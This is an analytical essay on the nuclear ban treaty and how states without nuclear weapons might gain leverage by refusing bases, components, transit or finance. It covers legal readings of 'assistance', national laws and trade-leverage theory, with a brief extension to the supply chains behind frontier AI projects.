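# Refusing to host or assist: the nuclear ban treaty as leverage for states without the weapons, and whether suppliers of frontier AI could do the same

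## The nuclear ban treaty and the idea of leverage by refusal

Members of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) renounce nuclear weapons and promise not to help anyone else have them. A United Nations conference adopted the treaty on 7 July 2017 by 122 votes to one, and it entered into force on 22 January 2021. The Netherlands, the only NATO member at the conference, voted against it, and Singapore abstained. The states that have nuclear weapons took no part in the talks, and none has joined since.

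The treaty binds only states that have no nuclear weapons to give up. It can influence Washington, Moscow or Beijing only through what other states do, and much of what they can do is refuse to lend a port, host nuclear bombs, sell a missile part or buy a weapons maker's bonds. Refusal here means withholding territory, goods, services or money from a project one objects to. It gives leverage only where the other side needs what is withheld or cares about the disapproval that comes with the refusal.

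### Nuclear-armed states, umbrella states and the older treaty

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. At the beginning of 2026 they held about 12,187 warheads, of which 9,745 were available for military use. These figures come from the *Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor*, in which Norwegian People's Aid checks every state's conduct against the TPNW each year.

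Another 33 are umbrella states, which have no nuclear weapons of their own but rely on an ally's in their defence policy. Belarus relies on Russia, and the other 32 rely on the United States. All are in Europe except Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea. Many also take part in nuclear planning, join exercises that rehearse nuclear strikes, or make or maintain components. Norwegian People's Aid found that 38 states, including all 33 umbrella states, did something in 2025 that it classes as assisting or encouraging what the treaty forbids. The organisation's own reading of the treaty is fairly broad, since it counts endorsing a nuclear doctrine as well as servicing a bomber.

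Almost all of this is compatible with the older and much larger Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) of 1968. Under the NPT, the five states that had tested a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons but must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel did not join, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

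The NPT bars the five nuclear-weapon states it recognizes from helping other states get nuclear weapons, but it doesn't stop a state without nuclear weapons from helping one of the five build, maintain or deploy theirs. A government can let its factories make missile parts for a nuclear-armed ally, for example, without breaking the treaty. NATO's members also read the NPT as allowing a state to host an ally's nuclear weapons and train its own pilots to drop them, so long as the ally keeps control of the weapons. Some other states dispute that reading.

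The TPNW came out of impatience with this arrangement. In 2010 the five rejected calls to begin negotiating a full convention on abolishing nuclear weapons. Disarmament advocates then began to consider going ahead without them. Three intergovernmental conferences on the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons, held in Norway, Mexico and Austria in 2013 and 2014, built support for the idea. The resulting treaty is fairly short. It states the prohibitions and leaves most of the technical work of dismantling an arsenal to later negotiation with any nuclear-armed state that decides to join. This made it possible to finish the text without the participation or consent of the nine nuclear-armed states.

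### What the treaty forbids

Article 1 contains seven undertakings, which the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints with the rest of the text. Each party promises never to:

- (a) develop, test, make, otherwise acquire, possess or stockpile nuclear weapons;
- (b) hand nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone;
- (c) accept nuclear weapons, or control over them, from anyone;
- (d) use nuclear weapons or threaten to use them;
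- (e) "assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" to do what the treaty forbids its parties to do;
- (f) seek or accept anyone's help in doing such a thing;
- (g) "allow any stationing, installation or deployment" of nuclear weapons on its territory or anywhere else under its control.

For a state that already belongs to the NPT and has no nuclear ally, most of this adds little. The treaty goes furthest beyond the NPT in its bans on assisting and on stationing. The ban on assisting covers help to "anyone", including states outside the treaty, so a party may not help the United States or China with their arsenals even though the NPT lets both countries have nuclear weapons. On the usual legal reading, a contribution counts as assistance only if it is knowing and significant. Whether financing counts is disputed. During the negotiations, several states asked for an explicit ban on financing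 nuclear weapons, and others asked for one on taking part in nuclear planning. The conference left both out of the text, and those who think the treaty covers them anyway rely on the general ban on assistance.

Some of the less quoted articles matter as much to a state that wants to use refusal. Article 5 requires each party to prevent forbidden acts by people or on territory under its control, using criminal penalties among other measures. The ban therefore reaches shipping firms and laboratories as well as governments. Article 16 rules out reservations, the formal exemptions that states often attach when they join a treaty, so a government cannot join and exempt a particular base. A state that hosts foreign nuclear weapons may join while they are still on its soil, but it must then have them removed promptly, by a deadline that the parties set. None of the current host states has tried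 to join on these terms.

A party that wants to withdraw from the treaty must declare that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests and then wait twelve months, or longer if it is at war when the year ends. A government under pressure from a powerful ally therefore cannot leave immediately, which should make its refusal easier to believe. This protection is limited because each state decides for itself which events count as extraordinary. Some negotiators disliked the withdrawal clause for that reason but accepted it as a compromise.

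Under the ordinary law of treaties, an agreement binds only the states that consent to it. The United States has not joined the TPNW, so it does not breach the treaty when it builds a nuclear warhead or stores one in Europe.

### Who has joined, and what the first review produced

At the end of 2025 the treaty had 74 parties and 25 further signatories, states that had signed but not yet ratified it and so were not yet bound by it. Together they made up 99 of the 197 eligible states. Tonga has since become a party and Gabon a signatory. When the first Review Conference opened on 30 November 2026, the treaty had 75 parties and 26 further signatories, according to the UN news service's report in allAfrica, *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026).

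Where the treaty's members are is more informative than how many there are. About three-quarters of the states in the Americas are parties, and every African state has joined, signed or voted in favour at the United Nations. Europe has five parties (Austria, Ireland, Malta, San Marino and the Holy See) and one signatory, Liechtenstein, while 33 of its 47 states voted against the treaty in the General Assembly in 2025. Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026) lists the NATO countries, South Korea, Australia and Japan as absent alongside the nuclear-armed states. Membership is lowest among the governments that nuclear-armed states rely on for bases, parts and political support.

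The Review Conference met at UN headquarters in New York until 4 December under Xolisa Mabhongo, an ambassador of South Africa, which once built nuclear weapons and dismantled them. Its task was to examine how far the treaty was advancing its goals and how the parties were carrying out the Vienna Action Plan, a programme of work from their first meeting in 2022, according to *TPNW First Review Conference* by the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), the coalition that won the 2017 Nobel Peace Prize. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting. Another 46 countries attended as observers, according to an Associated Press report published in the Daily Sitka Sentinel, *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

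The ban treaty's parties adopted a political declaration and nine decisions, all by consensus, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). Consensus has become hard to reach among the NPT's members, whose latest review conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed outcome. Agreement is much easier among the ban treaty's parties because none of the nuclear-armed states takes part.

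The best-documented decision is to have the UN manage a programme that matches communities harmed by nuclear test explosions with offers of money from governments and others. The parties put off a more ambitious plan for an international trust fund. Akira Kawasaki, a Japanese campaigner, also reports progress on recruiting new members, on verifying disarmament and on gender. *核兵器の禁止から廃絶へ* ("From the prohibition of nuclear weapons to their abolition") (Kawasaki, 2026) describes the outcome as a pledge by governments and civil society to keep acting together.

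The conference seems to have added little that bears on refusal. The Daily Sitka Sentinel report mentions no decision on assistance, hosting or the financing of weapons. The declaration comes closer to these subjects, but its language is that of condemnation. It attacks "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts, doctrines and policies", as quoted in Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026), and calls on all states outside the treaty to join. It also says it is imperative to end reliance on nuclear weapons in military doctrine immediately, a demand aimed at umbrella states as much as at their protectors. Among the developments that alarmed the parties, Kawasaki singles out moves to deploy new types of nuclear weapon, and connects them with a current debate in Japan over whether to relax its long-standing rule against letting nuclear weapons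 into the country.

### Two routes from refusal to influence

Supporters expect the treaty to influence nuclear-armed states in two ways, which are useful to separate because each requires different evidence.

The material route is the simpler of the two. A nuclear-armed state relies on something that belongs to another country, such as an airfield, a harbour, a specialised component or a line of credit, and the owner withdraws it. If the substitute is slow to arrive, expensive or inferior, the weapons programme suffers and the government has a reason to bargain. The leverage depends mostly on how soon the state can get the same thing elsewhere. If a neighbour offers an equivalent airfield within a month, the bombers move there and the state has little reason to bargain.

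The social route works through stigma, and a state can use it without having supplied anything. Each government that joins adds to the number that treat nuclear weapons as illegitimate, and supporters expect this eventually to influence voters and parliaments in allied countries and companies that care about their reputation. The conference in Mexico in 2014 concluded that a type of weapon is usually prohibited before it is eliminated, and that the prohibition stimulates its elimination. Norwegian People's Aid similarly claims that every new non-nuclear member "strengthens political pressure for nuclear disarmament". The social route often leads to the material one, because the stigma is supposed to lead institutions that do have something to withhold, such as a Dutch pension fund or a German parliament, to withhold it.

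Melissa Parke, who heads ICAN, offered some evidence for the social route at the close of the Review Conference. Britain had opened an inquiry into the veterans of its nuclear tests the week before the conference, and France had widened its law on compensating victims of its own tests while the conference was under way. Parke told reporters that both governments knew this was a key issue for the conference. The timing is only suggestive, since either government could have had domestic reasons to act. Both concessions also concern damage from past tests and don't remove any warheads.

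The number of warheads available for use, however, has risen every year since 2017, when the treaty was adopted and the number reached a low of 9,272. In March 2026 France announced the first increase in its arsenal in decades. Many umbrella states have taken a larger part in nuclear exercises since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and politicians in Germany, Japan, Poland and South Korea have discussed acquiring nuclear weapons. Norwegian People's Aid, which supports the treaty, attributes these trends mainly to changing relations between the major powers. That is plausible, and no one can know how many warheads there would be without the treaty. Still, stockpile numbers don't support the claim that stigma already restrains the nuclear-armed states, so anyone who makes that claim needs other evidence.

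Critics of the treaty object more directly that the states that join supply nothing they could withhold. The United States loses nothing when San Marino promises not to host American missiles. Figures from Norwegian People's Aid, which supports the treaty, give this objection some support. It counted 43 states whose conduct in 2025 conflicted with the treaty's prohibitions, and all of them were outside the treaty, so by this count none of the states that refuse are also suppliers.

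I would be a mistake to read too much into that zero.

A party that obeys the treaty will never appear on such a list, whether it gave up something valuable to join or had nothing to give up. Some members have territory that nuclear-armed states once wanted badly. The Soviet Union tested weapons in what is now Kazakhstan, Britain and the United States tested theirs in what is now Kiribati, and both countries are parties today. Algeria, where France tested in the desert, has signed. Membership closes a country's territory to future tests, but explosive testing has largely ended, so the nuclear-armed states lose little for now. To answer the critics properly, supporters would need a case in which a state withdrew something that a nuclear-armed state was using and could not easily replace.

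### Frontier AI projects and what they buy abroad

The same question arises for frontier AI projects, in which companies or states train and run the most capable artificial intelligence models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run such projects in the United States, and DeepSeek is among those that do so in China. Training a model means adjusting billions of internal numbers until it performs well. Both training and running a model take enormous amounts of compute, the processing capacity of specialised chips housed in data centers. Much of what goes into that capacity crosses a border. The American company Nvidia designs many of the leading AI chips, but TSMC makes them in Taiwan with machines from the Dutch company ASML, and much of the memory used with them comes from South Korea. Data centers need land and a lot of steady electricity, which AI companies have sought in the Gulf and the Nordic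 countries as well as at home. Foreign investors, including Gulf state funds, provide part of the money. The critics' objection to the TPNW, that those who refuse have nothing to withhold, is therefore much weaker here. The Dutch government, for example, can decide whether ASML exports a machine that frontier AI projects depend on, even though the Netherlands has no project to rival the American ones.

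## Deciding which acts to forbid and writing them into law

A government must decide what counts as help before it can refuse to give it. Almost every state contributes a little to somebody's nuclear arsenal through trade, if only by selling metals on the world market. No government could follow a rule that banned all such contributions. A ban on selling finished warheads alone would be easy to follow, but it would place no burden on the nuclear-armed states. The ban treaty forbids its parties to "assist" but doesn't define the word, so much of the treaty's practical force depends on how they interpret it.

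### What counts as assistance

Norwegian People's Aid sets out a detailed reading in its Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor. On this reading, a state assists a forbidden act when all of the following are true:

- its conduct has a causal link to the act;
- its conduct contributes significantly to the act, even if the act could have happened without it;
- it knows that its conduct will assist the act in the ordinary course of events;
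- the act is already under way or close in time, and not just a theoretical possibility.

Examples of assistance include lending money for weapons production, exporting a component, giving conventional military support to a nuclear bombing mission, providing expert advice, and seconding scientists to another state's weapons programme. Doing nothing can also count, for example when a government knows that a factory on its territory makes warhead parts and lets it continue.

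A contribution can be significant without being essential, so a supplier can't defend itself by saying that a competitor would have made the sale. Whether a sale is illegal is therefore a separate question from whether refusing it gives the supplier leverage. A party to the treaty would have to refuse to sell a rocket motor to a nuclear-armed state even if that state could buy the same motor from another country within weeks and the refusal delayed nothing.

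The knowledge condition applies whatever the state's motives. A government that licenses the export of a missile engine for the money is treated the same as one that wants its ally to have more missiles. The timing condition keeps the rule from being too broad. A university that teaches physics to a student who joins a weapons laboratory ten years later has not assisted the laboratory.

The same clause also forbids encouragement and inducement. To encourage is to persuade, or try to persuade, someone to do something forbidden or to keep doing it. The attempt need not succeed, so an official statement in favour of an ally's nuclear weapons is enough, and the encouragement continues until the state clearly withdraws the statement or events make it obsolete. Inducement is a form of encouragement in which a state offers something in exchange for the forbidden act, such as a new runway for an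 ally that agrees to station its bombs there.

Lawyers don't need to decide which of the three an act is, since the breach is the same. The difference matters to a state seeking leverage, because withdrawing an endorsement takes nothing material away from anyone. Norwegian People's Aid's table of the 33 umbrella states' conduct in 2025 lists 17, including Canada, Japan and South Korea, only for endorsing nuclear doctrine and taking part in nuclear planning, which it treats as encouragement. The other 16 did something more tangible, such as providing aircraft, joining nuclear exercises, guarding bombs or letting companies make parts. An earlier edition, Norwegian People's Aid's *Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor 2019* (2019), counted the two groups separately and found 11 states that assisted and 34 that encouraged or induced, with some in both. Separate counts better show where refusal could have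 a material effect.

### The general rule on complicity and the older weapons treaties

International law already had a general rule against helping another state break it. The International Law Commission, a body of legal experts elected by the UN General Assembly, put the rule into Article 16 of its articles on state responsibility in 2001. A state that helps another commit a wrongful act is responsible for helping if it knows the circumstances and the act would also be wrongful if the helping state committed it.

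This rule would do little against nuclear weapons, because it applies only when the state receiving the help is itself breaking the law. If Ireland sold a warhead part to the United States, which the ban treaty doesn't bind, Article 16 would not apply unless the warhead was unlawful for some other reason. The treaty avoids this problem by forbidding help with any activity "prohibited to a State Party". The sale would therefore breach the treaty, because Ireland could not lawfully build the warhead itself.

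In its commentary, the Commission agrees with Norwegian People's Aid that the help must be significant but need not be essential. It is stricter about state of mind, requiring the helper to act "with a view to facilitating" the wrong. Lawyers disagree about how much this requirement adds. Harriet Moynihan argues in the Chatham House paper *Aiding and Assisting* (2016) that a state has the necessary intent if it knows, or is virtually certain, that the recipient will use the help unlawfully. If the helper's purpose had to be to facilitate the wrong, an exporter that cared only about its profits might escape responsibility.

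The treaties on landmines and cluster munitions are closer models. The Mine Ban Convention of 1997 uses the same phrase as the ban treaty, "assist, encourage or induce, in any way", and the Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008 omits only "in any way". Norwegian People's Aid relies on these precedents when it describes the meaning of the terms as established, but state practice is less settled. When Britain ratified the Mine Ban Convention, it declared that taking part in planning or carrying out operations with forces from outside the convention was not, by itself, assistance, encouragement or inducement. Canada made a similar declaration. An umbrella state that joined the ban treaty might well do the same, and Norwegian People's Aid would object, since it classes taking part in nuclear planning as encouragement.

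Article 21 of the cluster munitions treaty lets parties cooperate militarily with states that might use cluster munitions, but a party may not expressly request their use where it alone controls the choice of weapon. The ban treaty has no such article. This could mean that its drafters wanted no exception for allies, or that ordinary military cooperation never needed one. The second reading is more practical, and Norwegian People's Aid accepts it for everything that doesn't involve nuclear weapons. On that reading, a party may stay in an alliance with a nuclear-armed state and plan, train and fight alongside it with conventional weapons.

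The precedent supports a broader reading of "assistance" where money is concerned. The cluster munitions treaty never mentions finance, but its ban on assistance is widely thought to cover it, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The prohibition on assistance, encouragement, or inducement*. There is more disagreement about whether buying shares in a company that makes nuclear weapons counts as assistance under the nuclear ban treaty.

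### Applying the test

Making the body of a nuclear missile is one of the clearer cases of helping to produce nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor treats the missile, its engine and its launch mechanism as key components of the weapon, along with the trigger and the fissile material (the plutonium or highly enriched uranium that explodes). A company that makes these components for another country's arsenal contributes directly to production and almost certainly knows what they are for. For example, the Belarusian company Volat builds the vehicle that carries, raises and launches Russia's Topol-M missile. The vehicle counts because of its launch equipment.

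Submarines and aircraft are not key components, but parts designed specifically for launching nuclear weapons are. A guidance system that would work as well in a conventional missile counts as a key component only if its makers intend it for a nuclear one. An exporter of parts that suit both therefore has to find out who will use them and in what, which is harder than checking a list of forbidden goods.

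Uranium exports are a harder case. Kazakhstan, the world's largest uranium producer, and Namibia, another large producer, are parties to the treaty. Nuclear-armed states buy much of the world's uranium for their power stations. The treaty's preamble protects the peaceful use of nuclear energy, and Norwegian People's Aid reads the treaty as forbidding the production or purchase of fissile material only when the purpose is to make weapons. Under that reading, parties may sell fuel for power stations but not for bombs.

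One tonne of uranium can replace another, so a country that imports fuel for its power stations can save its own uranium for warheads. Critics made this argument when the main suppliers agreed to open nuclear trade with India in 2008. Norwegian People's Aid noted in 2019 that Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States stopped producing fissile material for weapons in the 1990s and kept large stocks. Another shipment of reactor fuel therefore makes little difference to how many warheads they can build. The argument is stronger for a country that still makes fissile material for weapons and has little uranium of its own.

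China may be moving from one group to the other. It could have about 1,000 warheads by the end of the decade, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, but would probably first have to divert plutonium from its new fast-breeder reactors to military use. Until China decides to do that, any contribution of Kazakh uranium to its warheads is only a theoretical possibility, which the test leaves out. If China did decide this and Kazakhstan knew, sales that fed those reactors would be hard to defend, and sales to ordinary power stations would need a closer look. An exporter can protect itself by requiring peaceful use and inspection in its contracts. It can't rely on the NPT for this, because the treaty requires international inspection of nuclear exports to states without nuclear weapons, but not of exports to the five states it recognizes as having them.

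It can be hard to tell whether refuelling a bomber assists a nuclear mission, because many bombers can carry either nuclear or conventional bombs. Norwegian People's Aid does not presume that a given flight is nuclear. Parties may generally host and service such aircraft unless the mission is clearly nuclear. In March 2025 Norwegian fighters escorted a nuclear-capable American B-52 low over Oslo. The organisation did not find a breach in this or any other joint exercise with American strategic bombers that year, because it could not tell whether the exercises were meant to demonstrate nuclear or conventional power.

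There is no such doubt about NATO's annual exercise Steadfast Noon, which rehearses a nuclear strike. About 70 aircraft from 14 countries took part in October 2025. Some countries sent only conventional aircraft, which in a real nuclear mission would refuel the bombers, escort them or suppress air defences. Norwegian People's Aid considers joining the exercise to be encouragement. In its reading of the treaty, keeping tanker aircraft ready for such a mission could also be assistance, depending on how much they contribute.

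A test that depends on knowing a visitor's purpose is weak, because nuclear-armed governments usually refuse to say which aircraft or ships are carrying nuclear weapons, and a host that doesn't ask won't find out. A state that wants to refuse such visits needs a rule that works without the visitor's cooperation, such as New Zealand's law on visiting warships.

Every NATO member except France belongs to the alliance's Nuclear Planning Group, its senior body on nuclear strategy. Some scholars regard the group as a largely symbolic forum that approves what the most powerful members have already decided. If they are right, an ordinary member contributes too little for its participation to count as assistance, and encouragement is the better description. But planning for a strike expected in the near future would be assistance.

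An ally that joined the treaty would have to give up this role, but Norwegian People's Aid argues that it could stay in NATO by adding a footnote to alliance documents saying that it does not support the possession or use of nuclear weapons on its behalf. Members have distanced themselves from alliance language in this way before, and the North Atlantic Treaty doesn't mention nuclear weapons. But the Norwegian government concluded in 2018 that signing the ban treaty would conflict with Norway's obligations in NATO. The footnote argument seems stronger as a matter of treaty law, though it doesn't settle whether the other allies would accept such a member.

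Kazakhstan leases the Sary-Shagan range to Russia, which fired an intercontinental missile towards it in April 2024. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor listed Kazakhstan as the only party to the treaty in breach that year. The Monitor objected to the testing of missiles built for nuclear warheads there, not to the range itself. No such test seems to have taken place in 2025, so the number of parties in breach returned to zero.

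### Ships and aircraft passing through

A warship carrying nuclear weapons might cross a country's waters in a few hours or stop at a port for a few days. The treaty doesn't mention transit, although many negotiators wanted it to. Alyn Ware's *UN nuclear ban treaty negotiations* described the dispute during the talks in June 2017. Supporters of an express ban thought it inconsistent for a country to outlaw nuclear weapons but allow them into its ports, waters and skies. Opponents replied that nobody could verify or enforce such a ban, because nuclear-armed states don't disclose which vessels carry the weapons.

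The campaigner Ray Acheson (2017) answered this in *Affecting operations*, arguing that the treaty could forbid parties to allow transit and still not require them to inspect anything. Acheson added that weapons are especially vulnerable to accidents and attacks while being moved. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF) made the same case to the conference. Aotearoa Lawyers for Peace and PNND's *The ban treaty, transit and national implementation*, a working paper for the negotiators, cited New Zealand as proof that a ban was feasible.

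There is little record of which governments took which side. The conference discussed transit on 22 June in an informal session that campaigners were not allowed to report on. The best account may be CISP Kazakhstan's *The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, in which the research centre's director, Alimzhan Akhmetov, writes that a majority wanted the ban and that a minority, "in particular, Austria and Singapore", blocked it. This is one person's account. Austria's constitutional law of 1999 bans the transport of nuclear weapons in Austria, so the country had no need to protect traffic across its territory, and doubts about enforcement seem a likelier motive.

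Singapore's reluctance is easier to understand. The country lies on one of the world's busiest straits, and the law of the sea gives foreign ships, including warships, a right of passage through such straits and through territorial waters generally. A treaty requiring coastal states to stop nuclear-armed ships at sea would have conflicted with that right. A state may normally close its ports and airspace to foreign warships and military aircraft, so a narrower ban on visits and overflights would have avoided most of the conflict.

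Norwegian People's Aid fills part of the gap by interpretation. The treaty forbids parties to allow the "deployment" of nuclear weapons on their territory, and the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor interprets this as requiring no agreement, special buildings or long stay. Under this interpretation, a nuclear-armed vessel that enters and promptly leaves is only in transit, but if it lingers, that may count as deployment, and the host may also be assisting possession. The stay would probably have to last at least 72 hours in normal circumstances, though less would be enough at a time of high tension.

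The figure is an estimate, and the treaty's text contains no number. The estimate gives port authorities a number to apply, but a navy could evade it by scheduling visits to last two days, and it is unclear whether repeated short visits would count as a deployment. A government that wants a firm rule would do better to write its own time limit into national law or to allow no visits.

This has little practical effect for now, because the United States took nuclear weapons off its surface ships in the early 1990s and there were no publicly documented port calls by nuclear-armed submarines in non-nuclear states in 2025. That could change, because the United States is developing a nuclear cruise missile for its attack submarines, which visit foreign ports much more often than its ballistic missile submarines.

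### How far to rely on this reading

Norwegian People's Aid publishes its review in support of the treaty and of ICAN's objectives, as the 2019 edition states. The governments of Austria, Ireland, New Zealand and Norway paid for that edition. Austria funded the 2026 edition, to which two ICAN staff members contributed. No court has ruled on what "assist" means in the treaty. The parties have the best claim to settle its meaning, and some have their own views. Cuba, for example, declared on joining that financing a forbidden activity is also forbidden.

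The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor sometimes chooses a narrower reading of the treaty. It rejects some experts' view that nuclear deterrence is an unlawful threat to use nuclear weapons, because a general policy has no specific target. It was also cautious about the B-52 over Oslo. Other findings are harder to justify. It counts all 33 umbrella states as taking part in nuclear planning, including Australia, while noting that Australia has no formal consultations with the United States on the subject. A government can safely use the four conditions as a starting point, since they largely follow the general law, but it should check the findings about particular countries more carefully.

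### When a company's act becomes the state's problem

Private companies do much of the work that the ban on assistance covers. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor reads the ban as making a state responsible when a company operating there makes or maintains key components. Under this reading, a parent company may be responsible for its subsidiary, and a company can fall under the ban by joining a venture that makes the components, even if it contributes nothing material to the weapons.

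France's missiles show how far the ban on assistance reaches. MBDA makes the country's nuclear cruise missile, and ArianeGroup is the lead contractor for the missile on French submarines. Airbus Defence and Space, based in Germany, owns 37.5% of MBDA and half of ArianeGroup. Its parent company, Airbus, is based in the Netherlands and has an office in Spain, and the Italian company Leonardo owns a quarter of MBDA. Norwegian People's Aid therefore finds Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and Italy in conflict with the ban. If any of them joined the treaty, it would have to get its companies out of this work or make them restructure.

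Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a private company's conduct normally counts as the state's only if the company was exercising governmental authority, the state directed or controlled the conduct, or the state adopted it afterwards. So a commercial sale by Airbus is not an act of the German state just because Airbus has an office in Germany.

A party to the treaty would reach a similar result through Article 5, which requires it to prevent forbidden acts. It breaks that duty if it stands by while a company makes missile parts, so the question is what the government could have done about the company. The Netherlands might be able to do a great deal, because it could legislate for a parent company based there. Spain would have much less power to act if the company's office there had nothing to do with missiles.

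### What national laws punish

Article 5 requires parties to adopt national measures, including criminal penalties. The NPT and the regional treaties that create nuclear-weapon-free zones have no equivalent requirement. By the end of 2025, only two of the ban treaty's 74 parties had passed laws specifically to meet Article 5: Ireland in 2019 and Niue, a Pacific island state with fewer than 2,000 inhabitants, in 2021.

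Ireland's Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons Act makes it a crime to develop, produce, acquire, possess, transfer, receive, station, use or threaten to use a nuclear weapon. It applies in Ireland and anywhere else under Irish jurisdiction, such as on ships and aircraft. Anyone who assists, encourages or induces an offence is also guilty, and so is anyone who seeks or accepts such help. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment. Companies can also be guilty, and an officer who consented to a company's offence or wilfully neglected to stop it is guilty too.

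The Irish act leaves out nuclear testing because a 2008 law already banned it. But that law doesn't expressly forbid helping someone else carry out a test, or penalize company officers. A government that relies on several laws can easily end up with such gaps. Niue put everything into one act, with up to ten years in prison for individuals and fines for companies. Under that act, company officers can be guilty through negligence alone, which is a stricter standard than Ireland's.

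Most other parties rely on existing law. In at least 20 of them, including Austria, Peru and Mongolia, the treaty became part of domestic law automatically on ratification. But automatic incorporation is generally not enough to punish anyone, because a criminal court needs a defined penalty and the treaty leaves penalties to each state.

At least five parties to the treaty have older laws that cover most of its prohibitions. New Zealand's act of 1987 punishes aiding, abetting or procuring with up to ten years in prison. Austria punishes making, acquiring or trading in nuclear weapons with the same maximum sentence, and its general criminal code treats helping with a crime the same as committing it. Botswana and Cambodia allow life sentences. Mongolia's law also bans transporting the weapons across its territory, which the treaty does not expressly prohibit.

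Elsewhere the coverage comes from laws written for other purposes, such as firearms acts and anti-terrorism laws. Guyana's offence is broad and applies to anyone who possesses or transfers a nuclear weapon, whether or not the person is otherwise a terrorist. The bans in Indonesia and in Antigua and Barbuda apply only to people who have a terrorist purpose or belong to a terrorist group, so they would not cover an engineer who designs missile parts for a friendly government.

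The exemption for official permission is probably the most damaging gap. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor lists 19 parties, among them South Africa, Malaysia, Mexico and the Philippines, whose prohibitions don't apply to anyone with a licence or other authorization. That exemption makes sense in a law against smugglers and terrorists, who won't have a licence, but the most likely offender under the ban treaty is a respectable manufacturer with an export permit, and these laws would allow its work.

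Many laws also fail to punish assistance. Kazakhstan's penal code, for example, covers producing, acquiring, selling and using weapons of mass destruction, but not hosting a missile test. Ordinary rules on accomplices may not cover such help either, because they usually require the person helped to have committed a crime under the same law. An American engineer who works on a warhead in Texas has committed no crime under Kazakh law, or under the laws of most other countries. The law should adopt the solution the treaty's drafters found for states and make it an offence to help anyone, anywhere, with an act that would be illegal at home.

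Other laws don't apply to companies, or provide only for prison sentences, which a company can't serve. The International Committee of the Red Cross has published a model law that common-law countries can adapt. Even a complete criminal law is used mainly after a crime has happened, and prosecutors rarely learn of a shipment that customs officers had no reason to stop. A party that makes anything a missile builder might want also needs export controls that list the sensitive parts, require buyers to declare the parts' final use, and let officials refuse a licence.

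## How to judge whether a refusal will work

A government with the right laws can refuse a licence or close a port, but the state it refuses may go elsewhere. When the United States and Israel began attacking Iran at the end of February 2026, for example, the Spanish government said that the bases at Rota and Morón, which Spain runs jointly with the United States, were not available for the attacks. By 2 March fifteen American aircraft, most of them refuelling tankers, had left, according to *US aircraft leave Spain after government says bases cannot be used* (Waldersee, Latona and colleagues, 2026). At least seven of them landed at Ramstein in Germany, and the war continued.

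This was a conventional war, but a state that refuses to help with nuclear weapons has the same problem. It can estimate the effect of a refusal beforehand by asking four questions:

1. What share of the input does the refuser supply?
2. How long is the replacement time, meaning how long does the other side need to get the same thing elsewhere?
3. What does refusing cost the refuser?
4. How many other suppliers must also refuse?

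Replacing the Spanish bases took a few days, and Germany took in at least some of the aircraft. Spain's refusal could therefore do little material harm to the war effort, however many tankers the bases held.

### The theory behind the questions

The economist Albert Hirschman worked out much of this in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), a study of how Nazi Germany used trade to dominate its smaller neighbours. In 1938 Germany accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's trade, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2% of Germany's. Either government could have stopped trading, but only Bulgaria would have suffered badly. Hirschman called this power the influence effect. He thought it depended on how much the partner gained from the trade and on how long and painful adjusting to its loss would be. A dominant state could arrange its trade to increase this power, as Eichengreen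 recounts in *Barry Eichengreen explains why a book published in 1945*.

Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye refined the point about adjustment in *Power and Interdependence* (1977). They distinguished a country's sensitivity, which is how quickly and how badly a change abroad hurts it before it can respond, from its vulnerability, which is the harm that remains after it has responded. Two countries that each import a third of their oil are about equally sensitive to an embargo. If one can switch to its own wells at moderate cost and the other has no wells, the second is far more vulnerable. A refusal that hurts for only a week exploits only sensitivity, and a government can usually endure it.

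Both books deal mainly with pairs of countries. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) looks at whole networks, which tend to concentrate on a few hubs because each newcomer gains most by joining where the others already are. SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels that carries payment messages between banks, grew from about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 to about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. A rival would have to persuade thousands of banks to switch at about the same time. A government with legal authority over such a hub can cut others off from it, as the European Union did to Iranian banks in 2012. Farrell and Newman call this the chokepoint effect.

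Under the theory, a government can use a hub as leverage only if its laws let it give orders to the company running it. The United States, for example, has such powers over finance but not over much of the internet. States that share control of the hubs may have to act together. The theory doesn't cover ordinary commodities with many suppliers and no shared infrastructure. An airfield in a region full of airfields is much like a commodity, while one on a mid-ocean island is closer to a hub. The few companies that make advanced AI chips are also closer to a hub.

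A chokepoint also gives those who depend on it a reason to find a way around it. Before the First World War, Britain had a near monopoly on the world's communications infrastructure, including undersea telegraph cables, and Germany responded by trying to develop wireless. Replacement time therefore has to include inventing a substitute as well as finding another seller.

Economists have recently begun to measure the power that trade gives one country over another. Liu and Yang (2025), in *International Power*, compared twenty years of trade dependence with records of dealings between governments and found that when one country's power over another grows, the two negotiate more. By their measure, China has outsized influence over its partners and the United States has less than the size of its economy would suggest, according to Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money*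 (2025). This is mildly encouraging for small suppliers, since leverage doesn't always match economic size. But more negotiation doesn't necessarily mean more concessions. Liu and Yang also found that countries adjust their trade to gain power when they expect a dispute, so a state that expects a refusal will probably arrange other suppliers first.

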